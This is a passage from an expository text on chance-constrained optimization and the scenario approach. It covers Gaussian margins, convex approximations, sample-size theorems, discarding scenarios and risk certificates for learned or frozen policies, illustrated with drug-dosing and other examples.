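For one linear constraint with Gaussian uncertainty, a chance constraint has an exact and convenient form. Take the constraint $a^\top x\le b$, where the vector of coefficients $a$ is Gaussian with mean $\bar a$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so $a^\top x$ has mean $\bar a^\top x$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x}$. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the violation probability is

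$$V(x)=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-\bar a^\top x}{\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x}}\right).$$

Requiring $V(x)\le\varepsilon$ and rearranging gives

$$\bar a^\top x+z_\varepsilon\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x}\le b,\qquad z_\varepsilon=\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon).$$

The constraint now contains a safety margin of $z_\varepsilon$ standard deviations instead of a probability. The multiplier $z_\varepsilon$ is 2.33 for a risk of 1%, 4.75 for one in a million and 6.00 for one in a billion. The worst case over an ellipsoid gives a constraint of the same form. For independent bounded deviations, a risk of one in a million needed a radius of 5.26, so knowing that the uncertainty is Gaussian allows a slightly smaller margin of 4.75.

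Suppose ten people get into a lift, and their weights are independent and Gaussian with a mean of 75 kg and a standard deviation of 15 kg. Their total weight has a mean of 750 kg and a standard deviation of $15\sqrt{10}\approx47$ kg. A lift that holds 860 kg is overloaded on about 1% of trips, and one that holds 1,035 kg on about one trip in a billion. A worst-case rule would let nobody in, because a Gaussian variable has no upper limit. The required capacity also depends on the covariance matrix. If the weights always rose and fell together, the standard deviation of the total would be 150 kg, and the lift would have to hold 1,099 kg to keep the probability of overload at 1%.

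### Why most chance constraints are hard

Nemirovski describes the Gaussian case as essentially the only generic one in which a linear chance constraint is easy to handle. In other cases, the first difficulty is that the set of permitted decisions is usually not convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and optimization software relies on convexity to find the best decision without searching everywhere.

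Suppose a clinic stocks $x_1$ units of one antidote and $x_2$ of another. On any day, there is a 1% chance that a patient needs one unit of the first and a 1% chance that a patient needs one unit of the second, but the two never happen on the same day. If the clinic can run short on at most $\varepsilon=1\%$ of days, it may stock $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. Stocking $(0.5,0.5)$, halfway between them, would leave either patient short, so the clinic would fail on 2% of days.

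The chance constraint lets the clinic choose which cases may fail, and each choice permits a different set of decisions. With 1,000 equally likely cases and a risk level of 1%, there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose the ten that may fail. Choi and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm to solve every large instance efficiently.

The second difficulty is checking even one decision. If $\delta$ has density $p$, its violation probability is the integral

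$$V(x)=\int_{f(x,\delta)>0}p(\delta)\,d\delta ,$$

with one dimension for every unknown. A grid of ten points per dimension would need $10^{50}$ points for 50 unknowns. Random sampling avoids the grid, but becomes too costly when $\varepsilon$ is very small.

The violation probability can be hard to compute even when the permitted set is convex. If the coefficients of a linear constraint are uniformly distributed in a box and its right-hand side is fixed, the permitted set is convex for $\varepsilon<1/2$. But Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a result by Leonid Khachiyan that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can compute the violation probability to high accuracy. *Chance constrained sets approximation* (2021) lists other convex cases but cautions that they hardly extend to joint constraints.

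### Safe convex approximations

Nemirovski and Shapiro replace the chance constraint with a stricter condition that a computer can handle. Any decision that satisfies the stricter condition also satisfies the chance constraint, but the stricter condition may exclude the best decision that the chance constraint allows.

The violation probability is the average of a step function that equals 1 when $f(x,\delta)>0$ and 0 otherwise. The step is what destroys convexity. So they put a convex function $\psi$ above it, one that is never negative, never decreases and equals 1 at zero. For any $t>0$,

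$$V(x)\le\mathbb{E}\!\left[\psi\!\left(\frac{f(x,\delta)}{t}\right)\right].$$

If the right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$ for some $t$, the decision is safe enough. Multiplying the condition by $t$ gives

$$t\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\psi\!\left(\frac{f(x,\delta)}{t}\right)\right]-t\varepsilon\le 0 ,$$

which is convex in $x$ and $t$ together whenever $f$ is convex in $x$. The optimizer can then search for the best $t$ at the same time as the best decision.

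The tightest choice is $\psi(z)=\max(1+z,0)$, which limits the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of $f$ in the worst $\varepsilon$ share of cases. That average can be hard to compute. The choice $\psi(z)=e^z$ gives the looser Bernstein approximation, which is easy to compute when $f$ is linear in independent unknowns with simple distributions, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The same idea gives the bound $\exp(-\Omega^2/2)$ for ellipsoids.

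The dose example shows how much each approximation lowers the allowed dose. With exponential sensitivity and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the exact dose is 0.217. The CVaR condition gives $1/(1+\ln 100)\approx0.178$, with a true violation probability of 0.37%. The Bernstein condition gives 0.131, with a true violation probability of about 0.05%.

Under the power law, both approximations allow only $x=0$, even though the chance constraint itself allows $x=\varepsilon$. The average sensitivity is infinite, so the right-hand side of the bound is infinite for every positive dose.

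In the investment problem, the Bernstein portfolio missed its profit target in only about 0.2% of simulated cases, although 5% was allowed. Nemirovski and Shapiro recovered some of the profit given up to this extra caution by running the method as if the permitted risk were 30%, then checking by simulation that the real risk stayed within 5%. This raised the profit from 5.9% to 6.9%. They also estimated that no portfolio meeting the 5% limit could earn more than 8.0%, so the remaining gap was modest.

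Joint constraints add a further loss through the union bound, which splits $\varepsilon$ between the requirements. An equal split keeps the approximation convex but adds caution. Letting the optimizer give a larger share to the requirements that are harder to satisfy would reduce that caution but make the approximation non-convex again. *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) encounters the same obstacle in a related problem.

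### What a chance-constraint certificate guarantees

A chance-constraint certificate for a decision $x$ is the statement

$$\text{if }\delta\text{ has distribution }\mathbb{P},\ \text{ then }\ \mathbb{P}\{f(x,\delta)>0\}\le\varepsilon .$$

The certificate applies to a new draw of $\delta$ from $\mathbb{P}$. It gives no protection against an adversary who picks $\delta$ after seeing $x$, and it doesn't guarantee safety for any particular patient. One violation doesn't refute the certificate, since it allows for some. Whether anyone can test a very small $\varepsilon$ is a separate problem.

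The certificate also depends on the assumed distribution being accurate. Suppose a modeller assumes exponential sensitivity with mean 1 and certifies that a dose of 0.072 has a violation probability of at most one in a million. If the true mean is 2, the violation probability is one in a thousand. If sensitivity follows the power law, it is 7.2%, about 72,000 times the certified level. In both cases the arithmetic is correct but the assumed distribution is wrong. Nemirovski writes that in applications, especially in decision-making, precise knowledge of the distribution is "an exception rather than a rule".

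## The scenario approach: replacing the probability by sampled cases

People who don't know the distribution of $\delta$ may still have many samples of it. For example, a hospital without a formula for how sensitivity varies between patients can measure it in a thousand of them. The scenario approach uses such samples directly. According to *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari, 2012), a decision-maker doesn't need to know the uncertainty set or the distribution if enough independent samples are available. The paper adds that modellers usually build their sets and distributions from finite experience anyway, so one could argue that every worst-case and chance-constrained method relies on sampling.

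### The procedure

The decision-maker proceeds in four steps:

1. Choose the risk level $\varepsilon$ and a second small number, the confidence parameter $\beta$, which is the accepted probability of drawing a misleading sample.
2. Calculate the number of scenarios $N$ from $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ and the number of decision variables $d$.
3. Draw $N$ independent values of $\delta$.
4. Find the lowest-cost decision that is safe in all $N$ sampled cases, written $x^*_N$.

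In the dosing example, the system measures the sensitivity of $N$ randomly chosen patients and picks the largest dose that is safe for all of them, which is 1 divided by the highest sensitivity in the sample.

The theory requires $f(x,\delta)$ to be convex in $x$ for each fixed $\delta$, but $f$ can depend on $\delta$ in any way. The required number of samples $N$ doesn't depend on how many unknowns $\delta$ contains, unlike the size of a grid.

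Scenarios can be real observations or draws from a model. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, note that the probability sometimes describes how often cases occur and sometimes only how much importance the designer attaches to them. The meaning of a certificate depends on which applies. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, designed a noise-reducing compensator for a system with four imprecisely known parameters. They drew 5,206 versions of the system and minimized the worst noise among them, which gave a noise limit that holds for all but 1% of versions, with $\beta=10^{-10}$. They generated the versions by sampling two underlying parameters uniformly from a square, so the 1% is a share of the square's area and need not be the share of real devices that would exceed the limit.

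*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* draws its scenarios from a controller's own recorded prediction errors. In tests on a model of a Boeing 747, this significantly reduced constraint violations. However, because the controller resamples past errors, drawing more scenarios can't produce an error it hasn't recorded.

### Support constraints

A scenario is a support constraint if removing it would change the solution. In the dosing example, the most sensitive patient in the sample is the only support constraint, because removing anyone else leaves the dose the same.

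Calafiore and Campi proved that a convex problem with $d$ decision variables has at most $d$ support constraints, however many scenarios there are. Suppose there were $d+1$. Removing the $k$-th would allow a decision $x_k$ that satisfies every other constraint and has a lower objective value than the current optimum $x^*$. By convexity, every point on the segment from $x^*$ to $x_k$ also satisfies those other constraints. On each of the $d+1$ segments, we can pick the point where the objective equals a fixed value slightly below its value at $x^*$. These $d+1$ points all lie in the same flat space of $d-1$ dimensions.

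By Radon's theorem, we can split these points into two groups whose convex hulls share a point. Each constraint $k$ has its own point in only one of the groups, so all the points in the other group satisfy it, and the shared point does too. The shared point therefore satisfies every constraint and has a lower objective value than $x^*$, which contradicts the assumption that $x^*$ was optimal.

This limit on support constraints makes it possible to draw conclusions about cases outside the sample. Imagine drawing $N+1$ scenarios, setting one aside at random and solving the problem with the other $N$. The solution can be unsafe in the case set aside only if that case is a support constraint of the full problem, and at most $d$ of the $N+1$ are. The case set aside is just like a new draw of $\delta$, so the violation probability, averaged over all possible samples, satisfies

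$$\mathbb{E}[V(x^*_N)]\le\frac{d}{N+1}.$$

With one decision variable and 1,375 patients, the average is at most 0.073%.

### The scenario theorem

An average leaves open how often a sample leads to a much worse decision. Calafiore and Campi first answered this with Markov's inequality, which shows that $V(x^*_N)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\beta$ if

$$N\ge\frac{d}{\varepsilon\beta}-1 .$$

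For a single dose with $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\beta$ equal to one in a million, this means measuring 99,999,999 patients. *The scenario approach to robust control design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) gave a tighter bound on the probability of a misleading sample, $\binom{N}{d}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-d}$, which reduces the number of patients to 2,139.

The definitive result came in 2008 from Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*. For every convex problem with $d$ decision variables, and for every distribution of $\delta$,

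$$\mathbb{P}^N\{V(x^*_N)>\varepsilon\}\le\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

Here $\mathbb{P}^N$ is the probability over the random draw of all $N$ scenarios. The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$. The theorem assumes that every version of the problem with finitely many scenarios has a solution. If several solutions are equally good, a fixed rule must choose among them.

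The two sides are equal for fully supported problems, which have exactly $d$ support constraints with probability 1, so nobody can improve the bound without assuming more about the problem. One of Campi and Garatti's examples is the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains 1,650 random points in a plane. Three numbers describe the strip, and the problem is fully supported. The probability that the strip misses more than 1% of the distribution is about $10^{-5}$. The 2006 bound on the same probability is 48.4, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1.

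### Why the formula is exact

For a fully supported problem, the proof begins with a solution based on only $d$ scenarios. Let $\alpha$ be its violation probability and let $F$ be the distribution function of $\alpha$. Now draw $m$ scenarios, where $m$ is at least $d$. A particular group of $d$ scenarios supports the solution if the decision based on those $d$ alone is safe in the other $m-d$ cases. Given $\alpha$, this has probability $(1-\alpha)^{m-d}$. There are $\binom{m}{d}$ such groups, and exactly one of them supports the solution, so the probabilities add up to 1:

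$$\binom{m}{d}\int_0^1(1-\alpha)^{m-d}\,dF(\alpha)=1\quad\text{for every } m\ge d .$$

Only $F(\alpha)=\alpha^d$ satisfies all these equations. The distribution of $\delta$ has dropped out, so the result holds whatever that distribution is. To find the probability that $V(x^*_N)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, set $m=N$ and count only values of $\alpha$ above $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{P}^N\{V(x^*_N)>\varepsilon\}=\binom{N}{d}\int_\varepsilon^1(1-\alpha)^{N-d}\,d\,\alpha^{d-1}\,d\alpha .$$

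Repeated integration by parts turns this into the sum in the theorem.

Some problems have fewer than $d$ support constraints. The smallest disk around a set of points has three decision variables, but two points far apart can determine it alone if the others lie near the middle. Campi and Garatti handle such problems by growing a ball around the solution until it touches the boundaries of $d$ constraints. A new constraint is at least as likely to cut into the ball as to exclude its centre, so the formula for the ball gives an upper bound for the solution. If constraints coincide in ways that complicate this construction, Campi and Garatti shift each constraint by a small random amount and then let the shifts shrink to zero.

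With one decision variable, the bound can be derived without this machinery. If sensitivity varies continuously, the chosen dose harms more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all patients only when the sample contains nobody from the most sensitive share $\varepsilon$. Each sampled patient falls outside that group with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the sample misses the group with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, as in the theorem with $d=1$.

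### Two different probabilities

The risk level $\varepsilon$ concerns future patients, while $\beta$ concerns the sample the system has already drawn. Even a careful procedure could, by bad luck, draw almost only insensitive patients. Campi and colleagues mention the extreme case of drawing the same scenario $N$ times. After a draw like that, the violation probability may be far above $\varepsilon$.

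If a million hospitals each drew their own sample, with $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\beta=10^{-6}$, on average at most one would end up with a dose that harms more than 1% of its patients. The staff at such a hospital couldn't tell this from their sample.

Making $\beta$ smaller requires relatively few extra samples because $N$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/\beta$. For a single dose with $\varepsilon=1\%$, 1,375 patients are needed when $\beta$ is one in a million and 2,750 when it is one in a trillion. Campi and colleagues therefore treat values such as $10^{-10}$ as zero in practice, although $\beta=0$ would require infinitely many scenarios. Lowering $\varepsilon$ increases $N$ much faster. With $\beta$ kept at one in a million, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of patients from 1,375 to 13,809, and very small risk levels may require more samples than anyone can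 collect.

### A dose from 1,375 patients

With $d=1$, the condition $(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\beta$ gives

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}=\frac{\ln 10^{-6}}{\ln 0.99}\approx1374.6 ,$$

so the system measures 1,375 patients. Suppose that sensitivity in fact has an exponential distribution with mean 1, although the system doesn't know this. The highest sensitivity in the sample is then typically about 7.6, which gives a dose near 0.13. In nine samples out of ten, the dose lies between about 0.10 and 0.16. A system that knew the distribution could give 0.217 at the same risk level.

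The difference arises because the distribution is unknown. Given the distribution, a system can calculate that 1% of patients have a sensitivity above 4.6 and set the dose to match. If it has only a sample, it has to choose a dose that would still be acceptable after a very unlucky draw. For the violation probability to exceed 1% in only one sample in a million, it must be far below 1% in most samples. In half of all samples it is below 0.05%, about a twentieth of what the constraint allows. Part of the reduction in dose therefore comes from choosing a small $\beta$. At $\beta=5\%$, 299 patients would be enough, and the typical dose would be about 0.165.

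In return, the scenario approach protects the system from assuming the wrong distribution. The typical scenario dose falls to about 0.066 if the true mean is 2 and to 0.0005 if sensitivity follows the power law, even if nobody notices that the distribution is different, and the 1% limit holds with the same $\beta$. At a dose of 0.0005, though, the system is again doing almost nothing.

Sampling can also bring back the do-nothing problem in a sharper form. If patients need a dose of at least 0.2, the chance constraint at $\varepsilon=1\%$ still permits treatment in the exponential case. But a sample of 1,375 patients will almost certainly include somebody with a sensitivity above 5, for whom 0.2 is too much, so the scenario program will have no solution.

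### Simpler formulas and smaller samples

When $d$ is greater than 1, the theorem gives no direct formula for $N$, but a computer can easily search for the smallest $N$ that works. For calculations by hand, Campi and colleagues give the sufficient condition

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+d\right).$$

Much of the apparent expense of the scenario approach can come from this shortcut. Choi and colleagues illustrate the computational burden with one decision variable, $\varepsilon=0.1\%$ and $\beta=5\%$, for which a standard bound gives 7,992 scenarios. The shortcut gives the same number:

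$$\frac{2}{0.001}\left(\ln 20+1\right)\approx7991.5 .$$

The exact condition $0.999^N\le0.05$ needs only 2,995 samples. *FAST*, by Carè, Garatti and Campi, takes a sharper explicit formula from earlier work. This formula replaces the factor 2 by $e/(e-1)\approx1.58$, and $d$ by $d-1$ when $d$ counts all decision variables, which gives 4,740 samples. With either improvement, $N$ still grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

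In larger problems, the number of decision variables often adds more to the required number of scenarios than a small $\beta$ does. Schildbach and colleagues point out that a constraint may involve only a few of these variables. In a plan with many steps, for example, today's safety can't depend on tomorrow's action. If a chance constraint involves only three of 50 variables, it contributes at most three support constraints. At $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\beta=10^{-6}$, the simple formula then gives 3,364 scenarios for that constraint instead of 12,764.

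The FAST algorithm of Carè and colleagues reduces the dependence on $d$ in another way. It first solves the problem with a small sample of about 20 scenarios per decision variable, then draws roughly $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\beta}$ more and corrects the solution once. If the goal is to minimize a cost limit that holds with high probability, the algorithm keeps the decision and raises the limit until it covers every scenario. For a problem with 50 decision variables besides the limit, $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\beta=10^{-6}$, FAST needs 2,382 scenarios, while the sharper formula for the ordinary method gives 10,096. The result can be somewhat worse than the ordinary scenario solution, but by no more than the amount the correction raised the limit.

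For other convex constraints, the algorithm needs one decision already known to be safe in every possible case. It moves the first solution towards that decision until it meets the constraints in all the new scenarios. Doing nothing can serve as the safe decision where it is in fact safe. For example, a dosing system would start from the dose based on the small sample and reduce it towards zero only as far as needed to make it safe for all the new patients.

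### Discarding scenarios

One extreme case can determine the whole scenario solution, much as it does under a worst-case rule. Suppose that the rare disorder that cut the worst-case dose to 0.001 affects one patient in 2,000, and that everyone else has a sensitivity of at most 4. A chance constraint with $\varepsilon=1\%$ still allows a dose of at least 0.25. But under the scenario approach, whether the treatment works depends on which patients happen to be sampled. About half of all samples of 1,375 patients include someone with the disorder, and the dose for everyone then falls to 0.001.

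Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, allow the decision-maker to look at the $N$ scenarios, discard $k$ of them and solve the problem with the rest. Any rule for choosing the $k$ is acceptable, as long as the final decision violates every discarded scenario. The bound becomes

$$\mathbb{P}^N\{V(x^*_{N,k})>\varepsilon\}\le\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

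In the sum, each discarded scenario counts like an extra decision variable. The factor in front accounts for the many sets of scenarios that the decision-maker might have discarded.

With a single dose, this factor is 1. A system that measures 10,000 patients can discard the 55 most sensitive and still satisfy the bound with $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\beta=10^{-6}$. About five people in such a sample would have the rare disorder, so the system discards them all and the dose stays at 0.25 or more. The next table shows typical doses for the two earlier distributions, at the same $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$.

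| Patients measured | Patients discarded | Dose, exponential | Dose, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,375 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 55 | 0.19 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | about 850 | 0.21 | 0.0085 |
| Distribution known | – | 0.217 | 0.01 |

The extra data help only because the system may discard some of the measurements. If it measured 10,000 patients and kept them all, the dose for the exponential distribution would fall to about 0.10. With 100,000 patients and about 850 discarded, that dose rises above the minimum effective dose of 0.2, so treatment becomes possible again. For the power law, discarding recovers most of the dose lost because the distribution is unknown, but even with a known distribution the dose could be only 0.01.

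Campi and Garatti show the same effect in a problem with one variable and $\varepsilon=20\%$. The probability of getting a decision that exceeds this risk level is about 3.5% both with 15 scenarios and none discarded and with 552 scenarios and 93 discarded. The average violation probability is about 6% in the first case and 17% in the second, so the larger sample comes much closer to the permitted 20%.

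They also measured the gain in a data-fitting problem with five decision variables, in which they sought the narrowest strip around a cubic curve that contained 2,000 random points. With every point inside, the strip was 6.08 wide, and the theorem limited the probability that a new point would fall outside it to 1.7%. Discarding ten points narrowed the strip to 4.32 and raised the limit to 3.1%. After 90 discards, the width was 2.06 and the limit 9.7%. The first ten discards achieved almost half of the total narrowing. Campi and Garatti set $\beta=10^{-10}$ for each of the ten strips they compared, which let them choose among the strips after seeing the results while keeping the total $\beta$ at $10^{-9}$.

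Discarding scenarios requires more data, and finding the best ones to discard can be a hard combinatorial problem. Campi and Garatti prove that, with optimal discarding and enough scenarios, the resulting cost is, with high confidence, no higher than the best possible cost at a slightly stricter risk level. A quick rule that discards one scenario at a time keeps the safety guarantee but not this bound on cost. *Uncertainty Partitioning with Probabilistic Feasibility and Performance Guarantees for Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) still lists the lack of explicit performance bounds as a weakness of sampling and discarding.

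Discarding cases also raises an ethical problem. In the dosing system, the 55 discarded cases are records of real people whom the final dose would harm. Any chance constraint allows harm to some people, but here those people's measurements are already in the data.

The factor in front of the sum can be large. With five variables and 90 discards, it is about three million. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2023), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, remove it by restricting how the decision-maker discards. At each stage, the decision-maker solves the problem, discards a batch of $d$ scenarios that includes all those holding the solution in place, and solves again. Under a technical condition that excludes degenerate problems, the bound is then

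$$\mathbb{P}^N\{V(x^*_{N,k})>\varepsilon\}\le\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i},$$

and some problems attain it exactly. For 2,000 points and 90 discards, this lowers the certified violation probability from 9.7% to about 8.4%. The strip itself might be wider, since the decision-maker can no longer pick the points one by one.

This method discards scenarios in batches of $d$. *Probabilistic feasibility guarantees for convex scenario programs with an arbitrary number of discarded constraints* (Romao, Margellos and Papachristodoulou, 2023) extends it to any number of discards, but its bound in effect rounds that number up to the next multiple of $d$. With five variables, discarding 11 scenarios gives the same bound as discarding 15, so there is usually no reason to stop partway through a batch.

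### The exact certificate

Without discarding, the certificate for a scenario solution $x^*_N$ is the statement

$$\text{if }\delta^{(1)},\dots,\delta^{(N)}\text{ are independent draws from }\mathbb{P},\ \text{ then }\ \mathbb{P}^N\big\{\,\mathbb{P}\{f(x^*_N,\delta)>0\}\le\varepsilon\,\big\}\ge1-\beta .$$

The guarantee holds for every distribution $\mathbb{P}$ if the problem is convex and $N$ is large enough for the sum in the theorem to be at most $\beta$. The inner probability is over a new case, and the outer one is over the sample. Other versions of the theory cover non-convex problems or calculate $\varepsilon$ after the solution is known.

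The certificate applies only to the optimal solution of the scenario program. Calafiore and Campi contrast this with earlier bounds from statistical learning theory, which cover every decision that passes the sampled tests but can require more samples and don't apply to some convex problems. If an AI system picks a different decision that is also safe in all $N$ cases, perhaps because it scores better on some other goal, the scenario theorem guarantees nothing about that decision.

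The decision-maker also must not keep drawing samples until one gives a convenient answer. If a hospital draws 1,000 separate samples and uses whichever allows the largest dose, the probability of a misleading result can rise from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

Unlike the chance-constraint certificate, the scenario certificate doesn't require anyone to write down $\mathbb{P}$. But the scenarios must be independent, and the future case must come from the same distribution as the sample. For example, a certificate based on a hospital's measurements of 1,375 adults doesn't apply to children.

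## Sampled certificates for learned and non-convex systems

The scenario theorem covers only convex problems, and training a neural network isn't one of them. If two settings of a network's parameters both give a safe controller, the setting halfway between them may give an unsafe one. Suppose a developer ignored this and applied the simple sample-size formula to a controller with a million parameters, with $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\beta$ equal to one in a million:

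$$N\ge\frac{2}{0.01}\left(\ln 10^{6}+10^{6}\right)\approx 200\text{ million}.$$

The exact condition would still require just over 100 million scenarios. Even then there would be no guarantee, because the proof relies on a problem with $d$ variables having at most $d$ support constraints, and a non-convex problem can have more.

Suppose a delivery robot must leave as early as possible, and each sampled case blocks one minute. If six cases block minutes 1 to 6, the robot leaves in minute 7. Removing any of the six would free an earlier minute, so all six are support constraints, although the problem has only one decision variable. A seventh case that blocked minute 7 would add another support constraint.

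The theorem also applies only to the optimal solution, while training usually stops at a network that is good enough. Most remedies replace the number of parameters in the bound with something much smaller, such as the number of scenarios that affected the decision.

### Solving first and counting afterwards

Convex problems with many variables often have far fewer support constraints than variables. In 2018, Campi and Garatti proposed "wait-and-judge" optimization, in which the decision-maker solves the problem, counts the support constraints and only then calculates the risk. The count equals the solution's complexity if the support constraints alone reproduce the solution, as they nearly always do in convex problems.

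Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, extended this to an interval with a lower and an upper limit. If $s^*_N$ is the complexity, then for every distribution of $\delta$,

$$\mathbb{P}^N\{\underline{\varepsilon}(s^*_N)\le V(x^*_N)\le\overline{\varepsilon}(s^*_N)\}\ge 1-\beta .$$

To find the limits for an observed complexity $k$, write $b_i$ for the product of $\binom{i}{k}$ and $t^{i-k}$. A computer then solves this equation for $t$:

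$$6N\,b_N=3\beta\,\big(b_k+b_{k+1}+\dots+b_{N-1}\big)+\beta\,\big(b_{N+1}+b_{N+2}+\dots+b_{4N}\big).$$

For $k<N$ this equation has two nonnegative solutions, and subtracting each from 1 gives the two limits, with any negative lower limit replaced by zero. With $\beta$ at one in a million, the results include:

| Scenarios | Complexity | Lower limit on risk | Upper limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
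| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 3.8% | 6.4% |

If the problem behind the second row had 400 variables, the original theorem would guarantee only that the risk is below about 47%. The last two rows have the same ratio of complexity to scenarios, 5%, and the interval narrows around it as the sample grows. Garatti and Campi prove in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach* that this always happens, so the ratio $k/N$ is an estimate of the risk.

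Garatti and Campi tested the interval on a problem with 400 variables. They drew 1,000 random points, each with 400 coordinates, and looked for the lowest set of 400 upper limits that no point exceeded. They repeated this 100,000 times for each of two data sources. The risk was distributed very differently for the two sources, but for both, the pairs of complexity and risk were concentrated in the region the theorem predicts.

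### Non-convex decisions

In non-convex problems, the support constraints often aren't enough to reproduce the solution. If two of the robot's cases block minute 3, removing either one changes nothing, so neither is a support constraint, but at least one of them has to stay. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, therefore look for a subset of the scenarios from which the same procedure rebuilds the same decision. One way to find one is to remove the scenarios one at a time, solve the problem again each time, and put a scenario back only if the decision changed. For the robot, this leaves one case for each of the six blocked minutes, however many cases it sampled.

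The bound follows from a short counting argument. Take any particular group of $k$ scenarios and the decision built from them. If that decision has a violation probability above $\varepsilon(k)$, it is safe in all the other $N-k$ scenarios with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon(k))^{N-k}$. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ such groups, so by the union bound the total probability of a misleading result is at most $\beta$ if

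$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{N}{k}(1-\varepsilon(k))^{N-k}=\beta .$$

This argument only requires the procedure to produce a decision that is safe in all the scenarios it receives. The problem need not be convex, and the decision need not be optimal. With 1,000 scenarios and $\beta$ set to one in a million, the risk is at most 5.4% for a subset of 6 scenarios and at most 7.7% for a subset of 11.

A sharper bound is now available for procedures whose decision never changes when the sample gains a case in which it is already safe. An optimizer that always finds the unique best solution behaves this way. Let $K$ be the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$. The new bound is the value of $\varepsilon$ that satisfies

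$$N\varepsilon\;\mathbb{P}\{K=k\}=\beta\;\mathbb{P}\{K>k\}.$$

For the same two examples, it gives 3.1% and 4.0%.

*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) lists the practical difficulties. Both the best solution and the smallest subset of scenarios that reproduces it may be hard to compute, though a larger subset still gives a valid but weaker bound. Nobody can say in advance how many scenarios will be enough, because the complexity can be as high as $N$.

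Most of this computation is unnecessary when the uncertainty enters as a separate term, so that each constraint has the form $g(x)\le b(\delta)$. Suppose a power company must choose which generators to run so that supply meets demand in each of 24 hours. For each hour, only the sampled day with the highest demand matters, so at most 24 days determine which schedules are permitted, however many generators there are. With 1,000 independently sampled days and $\beta$ at one in a million, every permitted schedule falls short on at most 6.1% of days, so the company doesn't have to find the best one. In a test on Spanish demand data, Gallo and colleagues found that this shortcut saved a great deal of computation and made the bounds only slightly more conservative.

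### What the count says about one sample

Garatti and Campi show in *On conditional risk assessments in scenario optimization* that, without further assumptions, there is no useful bound on the probability that the risk exceeds a given level, conditional on the observed complexity. The results above therefore do not mean that, when the complexity is 6, the probability that the risk exceeds 3.1% is at most one in a million.

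In their counterexample, the decision is a point in a plane that should be as low as possible but must stay above a curve set by each scenario. A share $1-q$ of the curves are V-shaped, with their tips spread along a horizontal line. The remaining curves are U-shaped and lie lower. A sample with two or more Vs has complexity 2, because the leftmost and rightmost Vs determine the solution. The complexity is 1 only if the sample contains at most one V, and then the solution violates practically every V outside the sample.

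With $q=10\%$ and 20 scenarios, a complexity of 1 therefore means that the risk is at least 90%, although the low count looks reassuring. The interval theorem still holds because such samples occur with a probability of only about $2\times10^{-18}$. The confidence parameter $\beta$ covers all the samples that the procedure might draw, not just those with one particular complexity.

The gap between the two statements is a matter of conditional probability. A sample that has complexity $k$ and also breaks the bound occurs with probability at most $\beta$, so

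$$\mathbb{P}\{\text{the bound is false}\mid\text{complexity is }k\}\le\frac{\beta}{\mathbb{P}\{\text{complexity is }k\}} .$$

The denominator is unknown and can be tiny. Garatti and Campi get a value for it from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing the data. They call the prior mild because it covers only how likely each complexity is, not how $\delta$ arises. A problem with ten variables has eleven possible complexities, from 0 to 10. Someone who considers every distribution over these eleven values equally plausible gives each value an average probability of 1/11, so the bound is false with probability at most $11\beta$. Garatti and Campi also derive more refined bounds and find that different priors lead to similar conclusions.

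For a hospital that uses the procedure once, the conditional statement is the one that matters. Choosing a very small $\beta$ still gives some protection. If $\beta$ is one in a million, even a thousandfold increase in the probability of a false bound would leave it at one in a thousand.

### Testing a frozen policy

A simpler method ignores how the developer produced the policy. The developer finishes training, freezes the policy and tests it on $N$ fresh, independent cases. A policy with a violation probability above $\varepsilon$ passes every test with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If there are no failures, the developer can therefore certify $\varepsilon$ under the same condition as for a single dose, $(1-\varepsilon)^N\le\beta$, and 1,375 tests are again enough for a risk of 1% with $\beta$ at one in a million. The number of tests is the same whether the policy has one parameter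 or a trillion. If $k$ tests fail, the certified risk is the value of $\varepsilon$ that solves

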